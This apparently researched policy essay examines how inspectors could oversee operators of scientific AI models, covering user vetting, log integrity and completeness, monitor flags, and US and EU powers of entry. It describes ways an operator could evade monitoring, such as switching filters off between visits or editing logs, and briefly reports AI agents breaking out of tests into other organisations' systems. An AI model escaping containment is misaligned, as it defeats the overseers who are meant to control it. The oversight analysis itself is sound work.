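| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that an inspector who reads a bad file will recognise it. A careful impostor's file may be neater than an honest professor's. If the inspector samples organisations instead of people, they could read every organisation's application and still know nothing about most of the users.

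Inspectors can improve their chances by also checking accounts that are more likely to belong to an impostor. They might pick customers with newly registered companies, accounts that share a device or a payment card, and administrators who added many users just after approval. Suppose these signs narrow the list to 500 accounts, with an 80% chance that the impostor is among them. Reading 300 of those files would give a 48% chance of reaching the impostor's, compared with 3% for a random sample of the same size.

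The 80% is only an assumption, and a clever impostor would avoid the obvious signs. Inspectors should also keep a random sample, which no applicant can plan around. With legal authority, they can also test the vetting from outside by applying for access under a false name.

### Getting a licence for a company that did not exist

GAO investigators have run such a test on the NRC. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how they invented two companies in late 2006 and applied for licences to buy machines containing radioactive material. Construction firms use these machines to measure moisture. The investigators sent one application to the NRC and a nearly identical one to a state that did its own licensing.

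An NRC examiner phoned nine days after the investigators posted the application and asked for changes, including a promise to bring the machines back to the company's office before moving them to a new construction site. The investigators faxed the promise, although the company had no office. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

The NRC had given its examiners 12 screening criteria, including a web search for the company and a call to a state agency to confirm its registration. But an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip these steps and mark them "not applicable". An inspector at an AI operator should look for staff who likewise check only the applicants who already seem suspicious.

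The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on how much material they could buy. They faxed it to two suppliers, and both agreed to sell. One offered twice as many machines as the investigators had asked for, with a bulk discount. The investigators bought none, but the two orders together would have contained enough material to permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours.

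The state did better because it normally visited applicants before granting a licence. When its examiner said she would visit the company's office and storage facilities, the investigators withdrew their application.

The NRC suspended its licensing programme for these materials and issued new screening guidance within two weeks of hearing the results. It also stopped assuming that applicants acted in good faith, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

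NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes how GAO tried again in the first half of 2015, with three applications under different company names. This time the investigators rented premises to show officials. Two of the applications failed, but the third produced a real licence. Site visits are clearly useful, but an applicant with patience and a little money can set up premises for the visit.

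In a third investigation, which began in 2020, GAO bypassed the regulators. It set up five shell companies with websites and forged licences from images it found online. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, two suppliers accepted the forgeries, and a third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent. GAO recommended that suppliers confirm such licences with the authority that issued them.

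An AI operator is in a better position, because it can check its own records whenever someone asks to use the model. The weak point would be a reseller that accepts a customer's claim to have approval. The reseller should confirm every approval with the operator, and inspectors can test whether it does by sending it a forged approval letter.

Some current rules would have made GAO's first test harder. A small security testing firm without recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old to get Anthropic's Red Team access. GAO's company was three or four months old when it applied. A regulator testing this rule would have to register its company well in advance and have convincing identity documents for the people behind it.

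A few test applications can reveal poor vetting. If an operator wrongly approves one bogus application in five, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. Ten refusals would be encouraging, but they would provide little evidence that the operator could catch a better-funded impostor. The regulator should tell as few people at the operator as possible about the tests, and make sure that testers who gain access never use it for anything harmful.

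### What a real name does not reveal

Good vetting can establish that a user is a real person, works for a real organisation and has its permission, and that the stated purpose is plausible for someone in that job. Vetting stops some people and makes others easier to trace, which probably deters a few more.

Identity and employment checks cannot establish what a user intends to do. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company described five cases (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). A scientist with a genuine post at a genuine institute could pass every such check, and more relevant expertise would make their application look more convincing.

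Users' intentions can also change after approval. Someone may join a laboratory to work on vaccines and become angry or desperate three years later, or come under pressure from a government. Rechecking users every year or two would catch a new job or a criminal conviction, but probably not a change of mind. To detect a change of mind, the operator has to look at what people ask the model. The vetting file is still useful because it gives investigators a real name and an employer to call.

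## How could an inspector check what the model was used for?

An inspector checking what people asked a model has to rely mostly on access records, which are the operator's logs of who used the model, when, with what permissions, what they asked and what it answered. A laboratory inspector who doubts the paperwork can check the samples in the freezer, but a conversation with a model leaves little evidence at the operator beyond these records. The inspector therefore has to establish that the records are reliable before drawing conclusions from them.

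### What a usable record holds

Suppose a virologist at a small vaccine company asks a restricted model about a virus's surface protein. A good record of that exchange would have seven parts.

| Part | Invented example | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Fourth user at the vaccine company | Find the vetting file |
| Time | May 4, 14:10:32 | Match it to the billing meter |
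| Model version | 3.2, biology filter on | Compare it with the licence |
| Permissions | Restricted virology answers | Check that the approval was in force that day |
| Question and answer | Full text | Judge whether the use fits the stated purpose |
| Safety flag | Moderate concern | See whether the automatic monitor works |
| Staff decision | Closed as legitimate on May 5, with a name and a reason | See whether anyone looked properly |

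Operators may neglect to record human decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that these decisions belong in the same log as technical events. The log should show who approved a release, who waived a rule, and who investigated an incident and on what evidence. Many organisations scatter this information across configuration files and emails, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened.

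How much an inspector can learn depends heavily on whether they can read the conversations. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports a simulation of AI failures in which investigators could diagnose 79% of incidents with complete logs of inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs, and none without logs. The incidents were synthetic, so the exact percentages mean little for a real company, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge a scientific question without reading it.

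### How long the records last, and who holds them

By default, OpenAI keeps business customers' questions and answers, along with the results of its automatic safety checks, for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversations with most of its models by default, but it keeps those with its most capable models, including Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. If an automatic system flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

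With thirty-day retention, an inspector who visits once a year would find the text of about 8% of the year's conversations, plus older ones that the monitor had flagged. The older records would be of little use for finding what the monitor missed. A regulator could require operators to keep restricted scientific conversations until the next inspection, or to set aside a random sample every week. The sample seems better for most users, because a year's worth of unpublished research in one place would be very attractive to thieves.

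Some customers do not let the operator keep their text. OpenAI offers approved business customers "zero data retention", and in August 2026 it announced a way to monitor their use. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automatic systems look for patterns across related conversations while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. In another version, OpenAI stores the text but only the customer has the keys to decrypt it. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and the customer decides whether to share more.

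Anthropic required data retention for its strongest models because some misuse is only visible across many requests. It expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since partly accommodated its customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that can keep the monitored conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

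This is a reasonable answer to a bank's worries about confidentiality, but it would leave an inspector at the operator with much less to read. A licence for a scientific model could rule out such arrangements for anyone with access to restricted answers. That need not change current practice much. In the meantime, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its strongest models without retention, but its *Covered Models* offers this option only for the Fable models, not for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards.

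Even without the text of the conversations, an inspector could still check other records. OpenAI keeps logs of changes to users, keys and settings even for customers with zero retention, and the operator must count requests to bill for them. Some records may also be at another company. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, that service holds the retained conversations.

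Users have good reasons to want privacy. A chemist's questions may reveal an invention months before the patent application, and a doctor's may include patient details. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after a conversation is flagged, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

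Inspectors should accept similar limits. They can do much of their work with metadata, meaning everything in the record except the text, and open a conversation only if it is in a sample or they have a specific reason to read it. The log should also record what they read. But an inspector who reads no text could not tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, so some loss of privacy is unavoidable. The operator should tell users about this when they apply.

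### Is anything missing?

The inspector first checks whether the log is complete by comparing it with a count from another source, such as the billing system. If the billing meter shows 10.0 million requests in May and the log has 9.6 million entries, the missing 400,000 could have several explanations.

| Possible explanation | How worrying it is | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests that the service is running | Innocent | Identical short messages at regular intervals |
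| Requests that failed before the model answered | Innocent | No output on the meter |
| The two systems end the month at different hours | Innocent | The gap closes when both use the same clock |
| Customers whose data the operator does not keep | Innocent if the licence allows it | Every request comes from an approved account |
| A breakdown in the logging software | Worrying even if accidental | All the missing entries fall within a few hours |
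| Staff or contractors using a route that has no logging | Worrying | The requests come from internal accounts |
| Someone deleting entries | Very worrying | Gaps in the numbering of requests |

The inspector then sorts the missing requests by hour, account and server. Perhaps 240,000 were automatic tests, 110,000 failed, and 38,000 came from customers with approved zero retention. The remaining 12,000 all came from one internal server on two nights mid-month. They make up only 0.12% of the month's requests, but the inspector should probably spend the rest of the day on them.

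Giving every request its own number and matching the two systems request by request is safer than comparing totals, because 50,000 duplicate entries could hide 50,000 missing ones. The inspector should also compare the amount of text, since one very long request can contain as many questions as a hundred short ones.

The check is only as reliable as the second count used for comparison. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that all four large providers it examined measure the text going in and out of each request. Customers check their bills and operators want to be paid, so both have an interest in accurate billing. But an employee's requests may produce no bill. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders usually get access through metered and logged channels, while employees may have much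 deeper access to the system.

To check internal use, the inspector needs to measure computing instead of sales. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer adds up verified receipts for all the work its chips have done and compares the total with the data centre's capacity. Invoices from a landlord or cloud company would give a rougher estimate. If accurate to within 5%, it could still miss 500,000 requests out of 10 million, so it might reveal a large unrecorded project but would not reveal one employee's evening of questions.

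Inspectors can also send the model their own requests and check that they appear in the log. If the operator loses 4% of entries at random, the chance that 100 test requests all appear is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%. Inspectors should test every route to the model, including those that staff and contractors use, because testing one route will not reveal a logging fault on another.

The inspector also needs the whole log. An operator asked for one customer's records can hand over ten genuine entries and leave out ten more, and testing the entries for authenticity would not reveal the omission. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which describes this problem, suggests downloading the full log and searching it independently, or sending each record to several separate logs as it is created.

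### Has anyone changed it since?

Next, the inspector checks whether someone has edited the log. One method that takes little computation is to give each entry a code that depends on both the entry and the previous entry's code. In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its code is the last two digits of the sum of the entry and three times the previous code. If the starting code is 05 and the first entry is 14, that entry's code is 3 × 5 + 14 = 29.

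| Entry | Original log | Code | Edited log | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 29 | 14 | 29 |
| Second | 27 | 14 | 20 | 07 |
| Third | 52 | 94 | 52 | 73 |
| Fourth | 31 | 13 | 31 | 50 |

Somebody has changed the second entry from 27 to 20, and every later code has changed with it. An inspector who wrote down the final code, 13, on an earlier visit will now calculate 50 and know that the log has changed. In this toy version, a cheat could alter another entry to bring the final code back to 13. Real logs use a mathematical function called a hash, such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to restore the final code after changing an entry.

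The inspector must keep the log's latest code somewhere the operator cannot reach. Otherwise the operator could edit an entry, recalculate all the codes after it, and present a consistent log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about the integrity checks in Amazon's cloud logs, which require users to trust Amazon. That is fine for most purposes, but not in a dispute with Amazon. If an AI operator sent its latest code to the regulator every hour, it would have at most an hour to change an entry without being detected.

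Sending the codes would take very little data. Public logs that use a related method already protect the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and checking a log of 80 million events takes about three kilobytes of proof, according to *Right to History* (2026). The codes also reveal nothing useful about what users asked. The log can hold a hash of each conversation while the text sits in a separate store, as in the design by Ojewale and colleagues, so the operator can still delete the text after 30 days without breaking the chain. If a user produces a copy of the conversation a year later, the inspector can check it against the hash.

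But chained codes protect only the entries that the software wrote. If the model answers a question and the logging software never records it, the codes will all still be correct. They will also be correct if an entry was false from the start, for instance because two people shared an account. An operator could therefore pass this check with a log that leaves out the most important conversations, so the inspector has to compare the log with an outside count first.

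### Is the licensed model the one in service?

A licence would presumably specify a version of the model, the safeguards that must be running and the kinds of user who may get restricted answers. The third check compares the licence with what is on the servers. The inspector can choose some servers at random, have an engineer calculate the hash of the model file on each, and compare it with the hash the regulator recorded when it granted the licence. Changing even one number in the file would change the hash.

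An operator can change a model's standing instructions, the filters that screen questions and answers, and the sensitivity of those filters without changing the model file. The inspector therefore needs a dated history of these settings and of who approved each change. The inspector can also send a confidential set of harmless test questions through an ordinary customer account and check whether the filters respond as they did at licensing.

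Special hardware could eventually make this check mostly automatic. Some chips can run software in a protected area and produce a signed record of what they loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using this technique at public agencies that assess grant applications with AI. Outsiders could then confirm that an agency used the approved model and instructions without seeing either. Ansari estimates that the technique is two or three years from being ready for AI services in general. The hardware exists, but none of the four providers offered such proof through its customer interface.

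Scientific AI operators need a further check because their licence would cover a model that only answers questions. Connecting the same model to other software can let it run programs, operate a web browser or control equipment. Anthropic sells several such tools for its general models and is previewing a standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices, with research laboratories among the first users. An operator might connect a scientific model to laboratory equipment because customers asked for it, without considering the licence.

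The inspector should check which tools the live system allows and search the log for answers in which the model tried to use one. This works for tools that the operator provides, but some tools run on the customer's own computers, and a customer can also write a program that acts on the model's text. The operator may then see only ordinary questions and answers, perhaps arriving fast enough to suggest that a machine is asking them. The licence could require customers to declare such uses, and inspectors could ask a few customers for a demonstration.

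An inspector's findings may soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and its users change. It recommends continuous automatic monitoring of settings, and findings that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Pathogen laboratories already need approval before they change their registered work. An AI operator could reasonably have to get approval before it connects a new kind of tool or weakens a filter, and report smaller changes afterwards, since requiring approval for every software update would be impractical.

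### What happened to the flags?

The fourth check is how staff respond when the software raises an alarm. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators examine whether an AI company's monitors cover its internal agents' important activity and whether staff properly escalate and review the flags they raise. Both questions apply equally to outside users of a scientific model.

An inspector can find some problems with arithmetic before opening any cases. If the monitor flags one in a thousand of the 9.6 million logged requests, it produces 9,600 flags a month. Three reviewers who each review 80 flags a day, 20 days a month, can review 4,800. Either half the flags go unread or the reviewers are working much faster than the operator claims.

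The inspector then follows a sample of flags from the first alert to the final decision. For each one, the record should show when the monitor raised it, who opened it, whether they read one exchange or the user's whole history, and what they decided. The inspector should check these entries against other evidence. If the reviewer wrote that they had asked the customer for an explanation, there should be a message and a reply. If the reviewer suspended the account, the access records should show that it received no answers after the suspension.

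A random sample will mostly contain harmless cases, so the inspector should add flags that reviewers closed within seconds, repeated flags from one account, and flags on the operator's biggest customers. If a manager reopened an important customer's account, the inspector should ask what new evidence the manager had. Some conversations that the monitor did not flag are also worth reading. The chance of finding a dangerous one is tiny, but the inspector may notice a whole subject that the monitor handles badly.

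Under the newer privacy arrangements, an inspector may be able to follow the records only as far as the customer. The operator can show that it sent the customer a warning, but perhaps not that anyone read it. These arrangements might work well at a large bank, whose security staff have good reason to catch a misbehaving employee. At a three-person biotechnology company, the warning could go to the person who caused it. Small organisations should therefore probably not be allowed to review their own flags on restricted science.

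The inspector also needs to know who can copy the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model elsewhere, without vetting, filters or logs. The inspector should get a list of everyone who can read the weights, ask why each person needs that access, and compare the list with the log of who has opened or moved the files. The comparison might show, for example, that an engineer who changed jobs in January was still opening the files in June for no obvious reason.

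Staff may also have their own versions of the model. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which are trained to comply with any request. A helpful-only version of a scientific model could be the most dangerous version on site. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, and what limits apply to different groups. An inspector would also need the employees' names, and should check that staff conversations with the model go into the same log as everyone else's.

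### Why counting works less well than for uranium

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by weighing what is there. If a store should contain 500 kilograms of uranium but contains 480, someone has to explain the difference. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft by checking that the file is still there. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls AI systems "trivially copyable". Network logs may show a large transfer, but only if they cover the route the thief took. Pathogens fall between uranium and model weights, because a thief can grow more from a stolen trace, but only with skill, equipment and time.

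Nuclear accounting can also tolerate small errors because a bomb takes kilograms of material, but a single answer from a model might be enough to cause harm. If a model received 10 million requests a month, a log that was 99.99% complete would still be missing 1,000 of them.

Software is also quicker to change than a building, so an operator could switch off a filter after the inspector leaves and switch it on again before the next visit. This would leave nothing like the traces of uranium that IAEA inspectors look for. A protected log of settings helps only if it records the change. This weakness matters most if the operator is dishonest. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 governance methods in the survey rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

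A laboratory inspector has time to check only a few dozen vials, but with digital records a computer can compare every request with every bill overnight and repeat the comparison the next day. Checks for ordinary carelessness, which is probably much more common than elaborate fraud, could therefore be more thorough at an AI operator than in a laboratory.

### What happens after the answer

An inspector visiting the operator cannot establish what a user did with an answer. A virologist may have used it to update a vaccine, left it unused or passed it to someone else, and the record of the conversation would be the same. The operator also cannot see what the same person asked another company's model, so someone who divided a project between two operators might look harmless to both.

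Records are also weak evidence of cause. Ojewale and colleagues note that a log can prove the order of events without showing that one led to another. If an accident happened at the virologist's laboratory a month later, investigators would need the laboratory's notebooks, its orders for materials and interviews with its staff to work out whether the model's answer contributed. An inspector who finds a worrying conversation can refer the case to the FBI or, if the laboratory holds select agents, to the officials who inspect it.

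## Does any regulator have the right to enter an AI company and see its records?

An inspector has to enter an AI company to pick an account from the live system or compare the log with the billing meter. No American regulator has a specific legal right to enter one and check who uses its models. The European Union has had a right of entry since July 2026, but it covers only some AI products and only premises inside the EU.

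Several other laws and bills let a government or private body demand documents or test a model. These powers can reveal a great deal, but the company still chooses which documents to send.

### When an American inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In September 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the non-public areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical company in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, but its name had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused entry without a warrant, although the statute seemed to allow the inspection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one.

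The warrant the Court required is fairly easy to get. A safety inspector only has to show that the agency chose the business under a neutral general plan, whereas police who want to search a house must normally persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime there. The judge can issue the inspector's warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019) cites a 1989 appeals court decision that lets Environmental Protection Agency inspectors enter on such a warrant without suspecting any wrongdoing.

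Officials can inspect businesses in some industries without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police asked the owner of a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart for his licence and his list of vehicles, and he had neither. They searched the yard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners should expect inspections. Even in such an industry, a warrantless inspection must meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what officials may search.

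*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the most useful case for AI because it was about a list of customers. Los Angeles made hotels record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because a hotel could not have a neutral official review the demand before being punished for refusing it. The review can be quick, and an officer who suspects tampering can guard the register until the review takes place.

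The city argued that hotels were closely regulated too. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It added that hotels need licences and must meet hygiene rules, as many other businesses do, but that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

### Could AI be the fifth closely regulated industry?

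Scientific AI lacks liquor's long history of regulation, but that may not matter much. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which allowed warrantless inspections of mines, the Court pointed out that a test based only on history would exempt new and dangerous industries, and gave nuclear power as an example. A model that can help someone redesign a virus also poses a risk much closer to a mine's than to a hotel's.

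An industry must already be subject to regulation to count as closely regulated. An AI company might qualify if it needed a licence and had to follow detailed rules on user vetting, records and filters, but probably not if it only published safety policies and reported incidents.

Warrantless inspections of such an operator would then have to meet the three conditions from *Burger*. The government's interest in preventing an epidemic is substantial. It is harder to show that inspecting without a warrant is necessary. The government would argue that an operator warned of an inspection could switch a filter back on or delete part of a log, but a judge can issue a warrant in secret, which largely solves that problem.

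Sending hourly log codes to the regulator could weaken the government's case for warrantless entry, because inspectors would have less need to arrive before anyone could alter the log. The case is stronger when inspections are frequent, because it would be impractical for a resident inspector to get a new warrant every day.

Careful drafting could mostly satisfy the third condition. The mining law that the Court upheld in 1981 requires at least four inspections of every underground mine each year, so mine owners know why an inspector has come. An AI statute could likewise set a yearly minimum, list the systems and records that inspectors may examine, and require a written reason for opening a conversation outside the random sample. A statute that let any official read any conversation at any time would closely resemble the Los Angeles rule.

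A court could reasonably decide either way on whether AI belongs on the list of industries that can be inspected without a warrant. The safest statute would therefore require inspectors to ask for entry first and get a warrant if the operator refuses. That would take some time, but the statute would probably survive a challenge even if the courts never added AI to the list.

These cases concerned the rights of the business, but the users of an AI model may have rights too. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to make an email provider hand over a customer's messages. Courts have not settled whether the same reasoning protects a chemist's conversation with a model from a safety regulator, and federal law on stored communications may add other limits. An operator cannot waive its users' rights when it waives its own, so it should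 get their agreement to inspection before it gives them restricted answers.

### Agreeing to inspection in return for a licence

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the operator agrees to inspections when it takes the licence. People can consent to a search, and the Supreme Court has treated licensees as having a weaker expectation of privacy. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), which concerned a gun dealer's locked storeroom, the Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that inspectors will look at the guns and the records. Reactor operators and pathogen laboratories are in much the same position, because their permission to operate comes with rules on inspectors' access.

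A government cannot require a Fourth Amendment waiver as a condition of just any business licence. If it could, Los Angeles could have saved its rule by making it a condition of hotel licences. Courts are more likely to uphold a condition if it relates closely to the danger and the applicant has a real choice about accepting it. A licence to give restricted answers about dangerous pathogens would meet both tests fairly well, since an operator could decline it and still sell the rest of its service. Courts would be more likely to strike down the condition if every AI company needed the licence to operate at all.

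Consent also changes the consequences of refusing an inspection. When Barlow's refused entry, the inspector had to go to court. An operator that had consented to inspection and then turned inspectors away could lose its licence and have to stop offering the restricted service, which is usually a better incentive to admit them than a court order.

### Most large regulators can already enter

A right to inspect AI companies would extend a common regulatory power to a new industry. Van Loo studied all nineteen large federal regulators and found that, since the Civil War, the largest have steadily gained authority to collect documents and enter private premises without suspecting wrongdoing. Finance, transport and utility regulators got these powers first. Health, safety and environmental regulators acquired them gradually, while consumer protection, competition and labour regulators have more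 limited powers.

The federal government has often created or expanded inspection after a disaster or a scandal. Congress ordered the inspection of slaughterhouses after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described vermin in meatpacking plants. After the 2008 financial crisis, it created the first federal agency with a mandate to examine payday lenders routinely. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department replaced the agency that oversaw offshore drilling with three new ones, and the number of offshore energy inspectors later doubled. AI inspection may also come only after a similar event, though it would be better to have inspectors beforehand.

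Van Loo also identifies a weakness, which is that the public seldom sees inspectors' decisions and courts often cannot review them. A president or an agency head can therefore expand or shrink inspection without a new law, much as the NRC cut its baseline hours in March 2026. Inspectors can also punish a company informally by visiting more often, because every visit takes the company's time and money. A law setting a minimum and maximum number of visits would limit both problems.

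### The EU can test a model without entering the building

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model is what training produces, and a system is the product people use, such as a chat service built on the model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and has had enforcement powers over them since August 2, 2026.

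Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Article 93 lets it order changes and, in the worst case, make a provider withdraw the model. A provider that refuses a demand for information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

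The Commission published draft rules for these evaluations in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the draft listed access to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and everything the provider's employees can reach. The draft also let the Commission make a provider switch off logging of its evaluators' activity. A Dutch business association objected to the employee-based standard because it would differ from company to company, and asked for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead.

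The European Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20. It keeps all these kinds of access but requires them to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model. Providers may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the work. The minimum time for answering the Commission's preliminary findings rose from 14 days in the draft to 21. The rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

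The Commission may switch logging off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Doing so has a sensible purpose, because a provider that could read the evaluators' questions might train its next model to pass the same test. But if evaluators came across customers' conversations on the hosting servers, the provider might have no record of what they had read, so the Commission would be wise to keep its own log.

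Article 92 gives the Commission very deep access to a model but no right to enter the provider's offices. The provider must grant access by a deadline the Commission sets, and officials could do much of the work from Brussels. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it. The access is also for evaluating the model, so an inspector who wanted to know which customers received restricted answers would more naturally request that information under Article 91, and would then depend on the provider's reply.

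### Where the EU does have a right of entry

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect on July 27, lets AI Office staff enter an operator's business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees, and seal rooms or files while the inspection lasts. They can also inspect remotely.

Inspectors must tell the provider the subject and purpose of the inspection, but the law sets no minimum notice period. The law builds on general product-safety powers that include unannounced visits. If a company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, with the police if appropriate. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge checks that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. This check is weaker than the one *Barlow's* requires,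 although under both a judge can approve a visit without proof of wrongdoing.

The AI Office can also order an operator to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This could preserve conversations that would otherwise be deleted after 30 days. If the Office issued an order in January, an inspector who came in December would have most of a year's records.

These powers cover systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. They also cover systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. They would probably cover a company that sells a scientific service based on its own general-purpose model, but they have two large gaps.

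First, the right of entry exists to enforce the Act's rules on systems, and few of those rules concern dangerous science. A service that answers biology questions is probably not "high-risk" under the Act, a category that covers uses such as hiring and policing, and the main high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The remaining rules mostly ban certain practices or require that people be told when they are dealing with AI. Providers of the most powerful models must assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but the AI Office enforces that duty through Articles 91 to 93. So officials could enter a Dublin office to check how a company labels AI-generated images, but apparently could not use the same power to check its safeguards against bioweapons.

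Second, the offices have to be in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Remote inspection helps with records that staff in Europe can open, but officials cannot visit offices in California. A specialised biology model might also fall outside the rules. The definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality", and a model that only predicts how proteins behave may not.

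### What the EU has done since August

The AI Office has mainly used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of the riskiest models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

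In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests also concerned how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. No regulator seems to have come closer to asking the questions an inspector would ask at a scientific AI operator.

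The Commission later also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three advocacy groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations.

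By December 6 the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was still assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

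Four months is a short time, and starting with questions is reasonable. But the AI Office may also have too few staff to do much more. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the three groups behind the letter, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The NRC had about that many resident inspectors in 2022.

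### American rules rely on volunteers and private auditors

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), so the order gives officials no right to enter a company or read its records. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from most companies as part of an investigation into deceptive practices, but it does not carry out routine safety inspections.

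California's SB 53 relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring a yearly audit, which gives an outsider access to the company's files. But the audit requirement does not give state officials the right to enter the company themselves.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would create something closer to inspection. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes two levels of checking. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. Very large ones would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would have access to unredacted records "at any time" and would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. If it found that a model posed an imminent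 catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

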